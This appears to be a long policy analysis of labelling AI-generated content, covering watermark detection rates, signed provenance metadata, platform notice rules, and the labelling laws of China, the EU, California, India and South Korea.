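In August 2026, writers faced a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that communications teams could put an AI signature on press releases drafted by people just by asking Claude to clean up, translate or format them. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, argued that the mark falls on grammar fixes that the law exempts, because the model applies it whether it writes a full draft or corrects a comma.

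A light proofread leaves little for a detector to find, as Anthropic pointed out a day after Stan's article. If Claude changes 12 words of a 600-word press release, and the watermark favours 65% of the words it chose, as in the earlier examples, the text will have about 2 more favoured words than expected. No detector could find that excess, because the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 12. If Claude reworded 240 of the 600 words, the excess would be 36 words, or 2.9 standard deviations. A detector set to a 1% false-positive rate would flag the text, although a person wrote 60% of it.

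A reader could correctly conclude from the result that Claude had probably helped, but would be wrong to conclude that Claude wrote the release. Anthropic says the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Schools and employers should therefore not treat a positive result as proof of authorship. Drafts and version history are much better evidence of who did the work.

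Translations are a clear example of the problem, because the wording is Claude's but the ideas may all be someone else's. The law firm Covington reported that the EU's draft guidelines of May 2026 counted translation as a substantive change that requires a mark. According to another firm, Stephenson Harwood, the final guidelines exempt translations, along with standard editing that does not change substance or meaning. Claude watermarks its translations anyway, so a strong mark on a translated article may be there only because the provider chose to do more than the guidelines require.

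File metadata can overstate AI's role too. Anthropic notes that people use Claude to convert files, and that the output can carry a mark even if the content came from elsewhere. If a press office asks Claude to save its own chart as a PNG, the file's signed record correctly shows that Claude processed it, but not who drew the chart.

### When most alarms are false

In the cases discussed so far, the detector was right and people misread the result. Detectors are also sometimes wrong, and how much this matters depends on how rare marked content is.

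Suppose people upload 1,000,000 items to a platform, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are AI-made and marked. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 990,000 would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. If the platform added a notice after each alarm, more than half of those notices would be wrong.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
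|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 | 98.9% |
| One in a million | 9,000 | About 1 | 99.99% |

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives an example with one million documents, 0.1% of them marked, and a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector raises about 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 47.4% of its alarms are correct. That share doesn't improve if the false-positive rate falls to a tenth while marked content becomes ten times rarer.

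By the same arithmetic, a mediocre detector is useful to a fact-checker. If half of 1,000 suspicious pictures are AI-made and marked, the detector from the first row raises 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 98.9% of its alarms are correct. The share is this high because the fact-checker has already picked out content that is likely to be AI-made, which a platform that scans everything has not done.

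### What reaches one in a million

Signed metadata is the only evidence here whose errors don't arise by chance, because a valid signature does not appear on an ordinary photograph by accident. Its errors come from people and software. For example, a signer may make a false statement, or a tool may record a trivial edit as AI use. The rate of such errors depends on who signs, and no formula gives it.

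In theory, some image watermarks can have a false-match rate of one in a million. If an unmarked picture produces 100 random bits, the chance that at least 74 match the provider's message is slightly under one in a million. But this assumes that each bit behaves like an independent toss of a fair coin. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false matches when they checked 85 unmarked images for a known message, which shows only that the rate is probably below 4.2%. Confirming a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3.7 million unmarked images with no false matches. Google and Meta have enough photographs to run this test and could publish the results.

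The rate of false positives caused by error correction varies with the kind of picture. TrustMark's built-in detector wrongly flagged three of eight high-dynamic-range photographs, which store a wider range of brightness than ordinary ones. Eight photographs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but three errors in eight is much too high a rate for labelling people's photographs automatically.

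A detector's false-positive rate can be higher than the rate it was set to give. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds for several research watermarks to give about 1% false positives, then tested them on 500 other images. Five of the seven methods exceeded that target, with rates from 1.7% to 3.4%. At 3.4%, the platform with a million uploads would get 33,660 false alarms, and only 21% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers had set the thresholds using just 100 images, so one or two images determined where a 1% cut-off fell.

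In the simple test for text, a passage with 65% favoured words needs to be about 250 words long for the chance of an unmarked passage scoring as high to fall below one in a million. An unlucky key can make the actual false-positive rate higher.

Forensic detection is not nearly accurate enough. Microsoft's report estimates that good detectors might be about 95% accurate on pictures that come from known generators and haven't been altered to fool them. If that means finding 95% of AI-made uploads and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, a platform with 1 million uploads, 10,000 of them AI-made, would get 9,500 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones. The report also warns that as detectors improve, people will trust their remaining mistakes more.

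A platform can improve weak evidence by requiring two kinds to agree. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of uploads and their errors are unrelated, both flag only 99 of the 990,000. The reduction in false flags is smaller if both detectors wrongly flag the same unusual photographs.

### Four rules for settling a conflict

Platforms can settle disagreements by trusting signed metadata first, by accepting any mark, by wording the notice according to the evidence, or by asking a person. The table shows the results of applying the three automatic rules to difficult pictures.

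| Rule | AI-made bridge picture with only a watermark left | Real photograph, with a record of AI removing a speck | Camera record and AI watermark on one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata first | No notice | "Edited with AI" | Shown as a photograph |
| Any mark suffices | "AI-generated" | "AI-generated" | "AI-generated" |
| Graded wording | "Probably made or changed with AI" | "Edited with AI", with the region outlined | No claim about origin until someone reviews it |

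Microsoft's report makes the best case for putting metadata first. It lists 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 give high confidence, and in each of them either the file has a valid record or a watermark leads to a stored one, and the record's hash matches. The report rates 10 of the others as low confidence and 18 as lowest, and finds that nothing can be asserted in the remaining 12. It advises companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the weaker ones for forensic investigators.

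This is a sound way to establish that a file is exactly the one somebody signed, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to add an AI notice. Under the report's procedure, a checker that finds a valid record does not need to look at the watermark, so it would miss the contradictions that Nemecek and colleagues studied. The procedure would be too cautious with a re-encoded copy of the bridge picture. Even if the watermark led to the right record, the report would rate the result as low confidence, because the hash no longer matches, and advise against showing it. Compression may be a reason to doubt that a press photograph is untouched, but an AI-made picture is still AI-made after compression.

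Accepting any mark avoids this loss but brings back the base-rate problem and the "Made with AI" mistake. It is especially risky for photographs with a valid camera record. Suppose a platform receives a million of these, 100 of which really have an AI watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so more than nine out of ten apparent contradictions are false alarms. At a rate of one in a million, it raises only about one false alarm, so nearly all the contradictions are real. A platform should therefore know its detector's false-positive rate before it trusts a detected watermark over a camera record.

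Graded wording handles more cases well. The platform can reserve "AI-generated" for pictures with a signed record showing they were wholly generated, use "edited with AI" for recorded edits, and name the company behind the watermark if a watermark is its only evidence. China's platforms already sort content into three grades of certainty. If the evidence is too weak, the platform should add no notice, and Gowal and colleagues list when to abstain among the decisions a large watermarking service must make. A missing notice would then mean only that the platform lacks good evidence, which viewers may not understand.

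Graded wording has a drawback, because vague notices made people more inclined to avoid content in experiments on simulated TikTok and Bilibili posts. "May be AI" on a genuine news photograph could do real damage. It is better to name the evidence, as in "Google's watermark found", because the photographer can dispute it and a fact-checker can test it. *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, from the African journalism organisation CJID, recommends a simpler scale that separates fully generated content, AI-assisted content and minor AI edits. That scale describes how much AI did, whereas the wording above also reflects how sure the platform is. A good notice needs both, since a platform can be certain about a minor edit and unsure whether an image is completely fake.

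### Review and appeal

People cannot review every alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the million uploads produce 18,900 alarms, and reviewing each one for two minutes would take 630 hours. Reviewers should instead get appeals, posts that are spreading fast, and cases where strong marks contradict each other.

A reviewer cannot see a watermark and learns little from looking at the picture. The useful evidence is the camera's original file, other frames from the same moment, or an earlier version with its record intact. The platform therefore has to tell the person appealing what triggered the notice and, if the record shows it, where in the picture the edit was. YouTube does not let creators remove a notice based on C2PA metadata. This is reasonable when the record shows that AI made the entire video, but a creator whose software recorded AI use by mistake needs someone who can examine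 the file and overrule the record.

People who post fakes will appeal too, so a platform that removes the notice as soon as someone objects leaves fakes unlabelled during the hours when they spread fastest. It could keep the notice during the review and add that the uploader disputes it. Honest photographers would still have a wrong notice on their work while they waited, which is a reason to set a short deadline for the decision.

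Appeals also correct only wrongly applied notices, because people who post unmarked fakes don't complain that the notice is missing. CJID recommends letting users report labelling errors. These reports could cover missing notices too, and a viewer who recognises the town's bridge and knows it never flooded has better evidence than a detector does.

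## What do the laws of China, the European Union and California require of each layer?

Platforms in Europe and California have so far been largely free to decide what to do when a notice and a mark conflict. Platforms in China have less choice because the law prescribes a different notice for each kind of evidence. The laws also differ in whom they hold responsible. Chinese law puts duties on the service that generates content, the platform that spreads it and the person who posts it. EU law requires the provider to add the mark and the deployer to give the notice. California's law covers large providers now and will also cover large platforms from 2027.

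### China: a duty at every step

Two Chinese texts have applied since 1 September 2025. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, set out who must label what. The national standard GB 45438-2025, which Geopolitechs has translated, specifies the form the labels must take. Some Chinese standards are only recommended, but this one is mandatory, which in Geopolitechs' judgement gives it almost the authority of a law.

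The generating service must add both a notice and a mark. The notice must name AI and state that the content is generated or synthesised. In running text, a superscript "AI" is enough. On a picture, the words go at an edge or corner, and on a video they go at the edge of the opening frame. The letters must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side is long, which is 54 pixels on a standard 1920 × 1080 video. A notice in a chatbot's window must stay on screen continuously, either beside the answers or in a fixed place in the window. Spoken notices must run at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute.

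The standard's examples of services that call for a notice include text-to-image generators in general, music generators, face-swapping tools and writing assistants. An AI-generated picture of a dragon would therefore probably need a notice in China, even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

The compulsory "AIGC" metadata field also holds a unique number for the item from the generating service and a second number from the platform. A file may keep only one copy of the field, which has room for only one platform. If the flooded bridge picture passed through three Chinese networks, the field could not record the whole route, but a chain of C2PA records could.

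Article 6 of the Measures tells platforms what to do with an upload.

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that declares AI origin | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

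The platform also writes its own details into the metadata and gives uploaders a way to declare AI use. This system is workable, but it ranks the evidence oddly. Content gets the firmest label when its metadata marks it as AI-generated, even though anyone can write that field, but only a "may be" label when the uploader declares AI use. The lowest grade also lets a platform act on forensic detection, so genuine photographs will sometimes be labelled "suspected".

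A generating service may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. Its user agreement must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling the content, and the service must keep records of such requests for at least six months. The mark stays in the file, and officials can still find out who received the content.

Anyone who posts AI-made content, including a private individual, must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or offer tools for doing so. The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

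### The EU: which content needs a mark

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks (paragraph 2) and notices (paragraph 4). The European Commission wrote its July guidelines on both duties to help national authorities apply the Act uniformly. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The duty to mark applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU or intends people there to use the output, wherever the provider is based. A company that retrains another firm's generator and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The duty also covers open-source systems, but someone who publishes only a component, such as a model with no application around it, has no duty under Article 50. The Commission only encourages model makers to build marks in, so people who download a model and run it at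 home may generate unmarked content.

The duty covers text, images, sound and video, including virtual reality. A video needs a mark in its soundtrack as well as its pictures. The mark, unlike the notice, is required whether or not the content could deceive anyone, so the dragon needs one in the EU too.

The Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's material. The Commission's examples draw the line roughly as follows.

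| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar, translating a text | Summarising a text, or rewriting it so that its style and meaning change |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing or inserting a person so that the picture's meaning changes |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing the colour of someone's skin or the shape of their body |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
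| Transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice |

The examples help with easy cases, but the test is whether a change affects "meaning, style or intent", and style is a matter of degree. A chatbot that polishes a clumsy paragraph may well change its style. A provider cannot easily turn off a watermark automatically when an edit is small enough, which is one practical reason Claude marks more text than the law requires.

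The duty does not cover some output, including computer code, single words, image captions and messages that only other machines will read. A film or game studio has to mark only its final output, not intermediate material. Companies can leave internal technical documents unmarked only if the content is strictly technical, reaches a limited group of professionals inside the organisations involved, and has safeguards that keep it there. If a video game generates scenes as it runs and marking them is not technically feasible, telling players about the AI can replace the mark.

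Providers must make a detector available as well as mark their content. The Act requires the mark and detector together to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. Providers may take costs into account, but the Commission judges feasibility objectively, regardless of a company's resources. A start-up therefore can't call a watermark infeasible merely because it has no engineer who can build one, since it can use someone else's.

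### The EU: which content needs a notice

The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include subjects that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic flood in an invented town can count. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or an elephant driving a car does not.

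Whether content is a deep fake depends on how it would appear to its foreseeable audience, not on the publisher's intention. The Commission does not assume an average viewer, so a picture that children or elderly people are likely to see may be a deep fake because it would fool them. The publisher does not have to consider people who see the picture only through unforeseeable reposting.

Context can take content out of the definition of a deep fake. In one of the Commission's examples, a television presenter walks through mountains while an AI-altered background shows how the glaciers have retreated. The Commission does not count this as a deep fake, presumably because viewers understand the animation as an illustration. By the same reasoning, the bridge picture might need no notice if its caption presented it as a forecast for 2050. The site would still be wise to add a notice, since captions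 are easy to overlook and readers expect photographs on a news page to be real.

Minor edits, such as the Commission's example of removing a passer-by from the background, usually do not turn a photograph into a deep fake. The Commission is stricter with journalism, where substantial changes to the background may mislead. In advertising, an AI picture needs a notice if it makes the product look better than it is, but a real car in front of an AI-made landscape normally needs none.

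Deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark, because people do not perceive it. They also cannot hide the notice, because the Commission does not accept information "hidden under layers of menu options". A deployer, such as an advertiser using Google's or Meta's tools, may use a platform's labelling function to comply, but only if the result is clear to viewers. An advertiser whose deep fake is disclosed only in a panel behind the ad's menu has probably not complied, even if it filled in every form the platform provides.

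A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the deep fake, but they may do so where it does not spoil the work, for instance in the credits or on an exhibition leaflet. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies. The lighter rule covers a film with a digitally rejuvenated actor but not a teleshopping video with simulated customers.

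The duty covers text only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this broadly enough to include a listed company's report to investors and a lifestyle article on diets and disease. It excludes novels, most product descriptions and a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

The exception for human review, described in the previous section, applies only if reviewers at least check the facts and the publisher makes the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. It no longer applies if software substantively rewrites part of an article after an editor has approved it. Newsrooms that use AI to shorten stories or adapt them for other formats after approval will therefore need a second check.

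### What the EU asks of platforms

The AI Act places no duties on platforms that only pass on other people's content. However, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to society, such as disinformation before elections. The possible measures listed in the Digital Services Act include prominent markings on pictures, sound and video that falsely appear authentic.

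This provision is wider than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers deceptive content made with any tool, including ordinary editing software. But it is much weaker than China's instruction to check each upload, because it is only one option on a list, and a regulator would have to show that the risk on a particular platform calls for it.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 gives companies a recognised way to meet these duties. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note from a Portuguese law firm. Signatories must carry out every measure the Code introduces with "will", but measures introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

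Providers who sign commit to different marks for different kinds of content.

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, sound and video | Yes | Yes | Everyone whom the content may reach |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes, unless very short | Everyone whom the content may reach |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | No, as there is no file to hold it | Yes | The provider may restrict it to verified experts |
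| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No | Not needed |

The Code requires two marks only until a provider can prove that a single technique performs at least as well as the combination. For now, no recognised benchmark exists, so providers test their marks themselves and the authorities can review the results. This is the weakest point of the Code, because it lists the damage that marks should withstand but leaves each provider to choose the test conditions and decide what counts as a good score.

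Signatories also commit not to deliberately remove metadata marks from files that users put into their systems. Their terms of use must forbid removing marks, and they may not sell tools for doing so. The metadata only has to record whether the content was made or altered by AI. Recording the system, the company and the time of creation is optional, as is offering a button that lets users add a visible notice.

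The free detector can be a published specification, a program or an online service. An online detector must delete each submitted file right after checking it. A provider may retire a detector only if the replacement can read the older marks. A provider that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities, because otherwise people could no longer check pictures from a bankrupt image generator.

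### One place to check by February 2027

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of these ways:

- a common method of access, so that one tool can send a picture to many companies' detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" inside the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector, run by a group that any signatory can join
- another solution that works about as well

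A tool that sends each picture to many detectors saves the fact-checker time, but the detectors' false positives still add up. A signpost avoids this because only one detector has to run. However, it may be easier to remove than the watermark, since everyone can read it, and the fact-checker would then have to try every detector. A shared detector for a shared watermark avoids both problems but makes everyone depend on one technology.

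That last arrangement already partly exists. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as companies Google is working with to promote trust across platforms. If several of them used SynthID and signed up to a common detector, Google would become the main gatekeeper for checking AI images in Europe. The Code partly guards against this by requiring any shared detector to be open to other signatories, including small companies.

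### What the European icon must look like

Deployers who sign the Code may use the free EU icon or design their own. Either way, the main element must be the capital letters "AI", with both letters the same height. The English abbreviation applies everywhere unless national language law prevents it. Deployers may choose the size, colour and typeface as long as people can read the icon. They are encouraged to state whether AI generated or modified the content, and the Commission's own tests support doing so.

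The icon should appear where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner of a picture, or near the headline of a text. On a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Sound recordings need a spoken notice at the beginning, in the language of the recording or in English. If the listener has a screen, as in many cars, the deployer must add a visible notice.

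The Code's wording on size and duration is looser than China's, so it suits more kinds of content but will produce more disputes. The Code could have included a minimum like China's for ordinary video without losing much flexibility.

Deployers also commit to review well-founded reports that a notice is missing or wrong, and to correct the problem without undue delay. A viewer who knows that the bridge never flooded could then report the problem to the publisher and expect a review, at least if the publisher has signed.

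### Signatories, dates and fines

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marks and 219 the part on notices, so 56 had signed both. Signatories to the part on marks include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Those to the part on notices include Getty Images, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

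Several important providers, including Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI, are not among the signatories for marks, although Adobe helped found the standard that the Code relies on. A provider that has not signed has the same legal duties as everyone else but must demonstrate compliance in its own way. The Commission expects it to compare its measures with those in the Code and to receive more requests for information. Such a provider has also not promised to join the shared detector arrangements, so a fact-checker may still need a separate tool for its images in February 2027.

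The duty to give notice has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, gave older systems extra time to add marks and detectors, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That extension ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect the same day, with higher fines, and labelling such an image does not make it legal.

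Pictures, sound and video made before 2 August need no mark or notice. For text, the date of publication counts, so an article that AI wrote in July and a site published in September needs a notice unless a person reviewed it.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption of the transparency guidelines until every language version was ready. By 5 November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in all 24 official EU languages except Romanian. The guidelines are not binding, so the delay mattered little in practice.

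The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion up to €3 billion. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. Authorities may reduce a fine if the company has carried out the Code's measures.

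### California: duties for the largest generators

California's *AI Transparency Act* (Business and Professions Code, 2024) applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. It took effect on 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment postponed the start.

A covered provider must put a latent disclosure, meaning a mark, in every image, video or sound recording that its system creates. The mark must convey four things, as far as this is feasible and reasonable:

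- the provider's name
- the name and version of the system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier

California's mark can hold the required details directly or link to a permanent website that has them, so a watermark that points to a stored record would fit. These details are optional under the European Code, but California's law is less demanding in other respects. The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, but the law does not require two kinds of mark. It also creates no duty to mark text, although its definition of generative AI includes text.

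The Act also requires a free public detector for images, video and sound. People must be able to upload a file or enter a web address, and software developers must be able to connect their own programs to it. The detector may show which system made the content but not data that could identify the user.

On the human layer, the 2024 text only requires the provider to offer users a visible disclosure. Users do not have to accept the offer, and publishers do not have to add a notice. A Californian news site could publish the flooded bridge without mentioning AI and not break this law. If the 2026 amendment removed that requirement, as its June text did, the Act now deals almost entirely with marks. The amendment may also have changed other details of these duties.

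A provider that licenses its system to another company must require the licensee by contract to keep the marks working. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act exempts services that offer only games, films, television or similar material not made by users.

### California's next steps: platforms and cameras

Under the 2025 amendment, large platforms must start reading marks on 1 January 2027. The duty covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and messaging services that let someone reach more than 100 people at once, if they had more than two million unique monthly users in the past year. A platform must look for origin data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users clearly what it has found, and let them inspect the details. As far as technically feasible, it may not knowingly remove such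 data or signatures.

This would ban platforms from stripping records, as every platform that Washington Post journalists tested did. It could also help viewers outside California, since platforms may find it simpler to preserve metadata everywhere than only for one state.

But the duty covers only marks that follow a standard adopted by a standards body. C2PA clearly qualifies, while a company's own secret watermark probably does not. A platform could therefore comply fully and still fail to detect that a cropped screenshot is AI-generated, if a secret watermark is its only remaining mark. The rule would close many of the gaps that Indicator found, but not the gap for screenshots.

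From the same date, websites that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly provide one that does not place the required marks. California's law would then cover the downloadable models that Article 50 largely leaves out. However, the duty applies only when a website knows that a system does not place the marks, and copies already downloaded will still work.

California's law requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users include a mark with the maker's name, the device and the time, and to embed such marks by default. This applies only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, so it will be years before most photographs have one. This is the only rule in the three laws that helps honest photographers show where a picture came from, instead of relying on the absence of an AI mark.

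The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can bring a case. One continuous violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, which may be negligible for a company with a million users. If a court counted each unmarked picture as a violation, 10,000 pictures would cost $50 million. The Act does not settle which way to count, and that determines whether the penalty would deter large companies.

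### The three laws side by side

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the notice | Generating service, platform and person who posts | Deployer | Nobody has to. The 2024 act made providers offer users one |
| Who adds the mark | Generating service, with details added by the platform | Provider | Provider with over a million monthly users |
| Type of mark | Metadata, with no signature required | Under the Code, signed metadata and a watermark | Any that follows industry standards and holds the required details |
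| Text | Notice, and a mark in files | Watermark above 200 tokens under the Code, and a notice for unreviewed text on public matters | No duty |
| Private individuals | Must declare AI content that they post | No duty | No duty |
| Free public detector | Not required | Required | Required, except for text |
| Platforms | Must check uploads and show one of three notices | Encouraged, with possible duties for the largest | Must read and preserve standard marks from January 2027 |
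| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marks from older systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Penalty | Under other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

A company that serves all three markets can combine the requirements in one file. It would write a C2PA record with California's details and China's "AIGC" field, embed a watermark for the EU, and put a visible label in the corner for China. However, a Chinese platform has to write its own name into the "AIGC" field, and if the C2PA hash covers that field, the change breaks the match. The record would then look tampered with to a checker in Europe, even though the platform was following Chinese law. Providers can prevent this by leaving the field out of the hash, but the field is then unprotected.

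### India and South Korea

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create or alter realistic synthetic content must attach a prominent notice and, as far as technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and show a notice. Routine editing is exempt. The government dropped a draft requirement that notices cover at least a tenth of a picture. Like China's rules, India's make platforms check content, but the penalty differs, since a platform that ignores India's rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

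South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it and must label the output. Realistic fakes need a notice that people can clearly recognise, while other output can have a machine-readable mark if the service also informs the user at least once. These duties apply to companies that provide AI products and services, not to a film-maker who merely uses a generator. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so a large foreign provider mainly risks damage to its reputation.

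### Enforcement

In February 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These actions targeted people who post, so the figures are weak evidence of how well generators and platforms perform their own duties, which affect far more content.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. National authorities supervise most others. Anyone can file a complaint. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories of the Code keep their commitments, so they may examine a watermark's quality only if someone tests it independently and complains.

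The companies for which Indicator found no public detector in August 2026 are an obvious place for enforcement to start. In the EU, systems already on the market had until December, but California's act gave older systems no extension. A covered company without a detector from 2 to 31 August would owe 30 × $5,000 = $150,000 if officials treated this as one violation a day. The breach would be easy to prove, because a detector is either public or not. Showing that a provider's watermark is less robust than it could feasibly be would take experts, test data and probably a long argument about the state of the art.

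## How should the two layers be joined?

A company can obey the laws of China, the European Union and California without connecting its notices to its marks. On the picture of the flooded bridge, the news site adds the icon and the image generator adds the signed record, but readers cannot get from the icon to the record. Anyone who wants to connect them has to decide who should add the notice and what information it should give people.

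### Origin or deception

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), an MIT policy brief, distinguishes two aims. An origin notice tells people how the content was made. A deception notice warns them that the content may mislead, whatever tool produced it. Both would cover the AI-generated flood picture if someone posted it as news. If the caption presented it as a forecast, only the origin notice would apply. A real photograph of a flood somewhere else would get only a deception notice.

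The brief gives three reasons for labelling content by its origin. People may have an interest in knowing where content comes from, even if it is harmless. A platform can often establish how someone made a picture more easily, and with less argument, than whether its message is true. People who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about origin. The argument for deception notices is that deception causes the harm, and spliced footage or a false caption can deceive people as effectively as AI-generated content.

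The wording has to fit the aim: "AI-generated" suits an origin notice, while "manipulated" or "deepfake" suits a deception notice. But when members of the same team tested nine such terms in five countries, people reported that either kind of term would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. An origin notice is therefore also a mild warning, even if whoever adds it means it neutrally.

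A label's aim should also affect how far the post spreads. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that platforms should probably not rank a post lower because of an origin notice, but perhaps should because of a deception notice. TikTok already blurs this distinction by letting users ask for less AI content, which reduces the audience for honest illustrators who use AI as well as for forgers.

### Five designs

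The generator can put a notice in the content itself. China requires this of many services, and the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a bipartisan US bill, would have required clear disclosures from developers. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of social media platforms, the video tools CapCut, HappyHorse and Kling AI add both a visible stamp and metadata to their output. The best argument for this design is that the content is known to be AI-made when it is generated, and the notice can reach viewers without help from a publisher or platform.

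Politicians who call for "watermarks" may not mean this design. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that policy documents use the word for invisible signals, for visible and invisible ones together, and sometimes for any method of tracking where content came from.

Platforms can read the marks in a file and show people a notice. YouTube, Meta and TikTok partly do this, and the European Commission (2026) expects marks to help the largest platforms label AI content. A single platform can add notices to millions of posts by private individuals, who have no duty in the EU to add their own. It can also correct a wrong notice without changing the file.

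EU law relies mainly on publishers to provide notices. Some publishers use the platforms' tools, such as the upload switches and advertising options that *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes. A publisher knows what a picture is meant to show, how much AI changed it and who will see it. It also has a name and address, so a reader who objects knows where to complain.

Notices could instead go only on misleading content, whatever its origin. Fact-checking programmes work this way, and the EU's Digital Services Act lists a similar measure for the largest platforms. Notices would be rarer and would also cover real photographs with false captions. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) gives this approach some indirect support by criticising the treatment of an AI notice as a sign that content is inaccurate or deceptive.

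Finally, cameras could sign genuine footage, and everything else would carry no notice. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft report, comes closest to this approach when it advises showing the public only results backed by a verified record. California will require makers of new cameras to offer such records from 2028. This design works with people's incentives, because a news agency wants to keep the record that shows its photograph is real, whereas a forger wants to remove an AI mark.

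### Five test cases

The designs are easier to compare on the same material, so suppose the town with the bridge has a busy week.

- A reader takes a screenshot of the AI-made flood picture and posts it as news.
- A newspaper photographer uses AI to remove a passer-by from a real photograph of the bridge.
- A comedian publishes an AI-made video of the mayor reopening the bridge from a rowing boat.
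- A press officer at the water authority writes a press release and asks Claude to polish it.
- Someone sends round a 15-second recording in which a clone of the mayor's voice tells residents to evacuate.

A sensible system would put a clear notice on the screenshot and the recording, a discreet one on the comedy video, and little or nothing on the photograph and the press release.

| Design | Screenshot | Retouched photograph | Satirical video | Polished press release | Cloned voice |
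|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator fixes a notice in the content | Works unless someone crops it out | Overstates AI's role | Works, but may spoil the joke | Overstates AI's role until the press officer deletes it | Fails if the tool adds no notice or the clip omits it |
| Platform turns marks into notices | Works if the platform can read the watermark | Often overstates AI's role | Works if the platform can read the mark | No notice, because platforms cannot read the text watermark | Works on some public posts, but not in private chats |
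| Publisher declares and labels | Works if the icon is inside the picture | Works | Works until someone reposts an excerpt | Works, with no notice needed after human review | Fails, because the sender will not declare it |
| Notices only on misleading content | Works, but late | Works, with no notice needed | Works if reviewers recognise the joke | Works, with no notice needed if the content is true | Probably too late |
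| Cameras sign genuine footage | No notice | Works if the editing program keeps the record | No notice | Does not apply | No notice |

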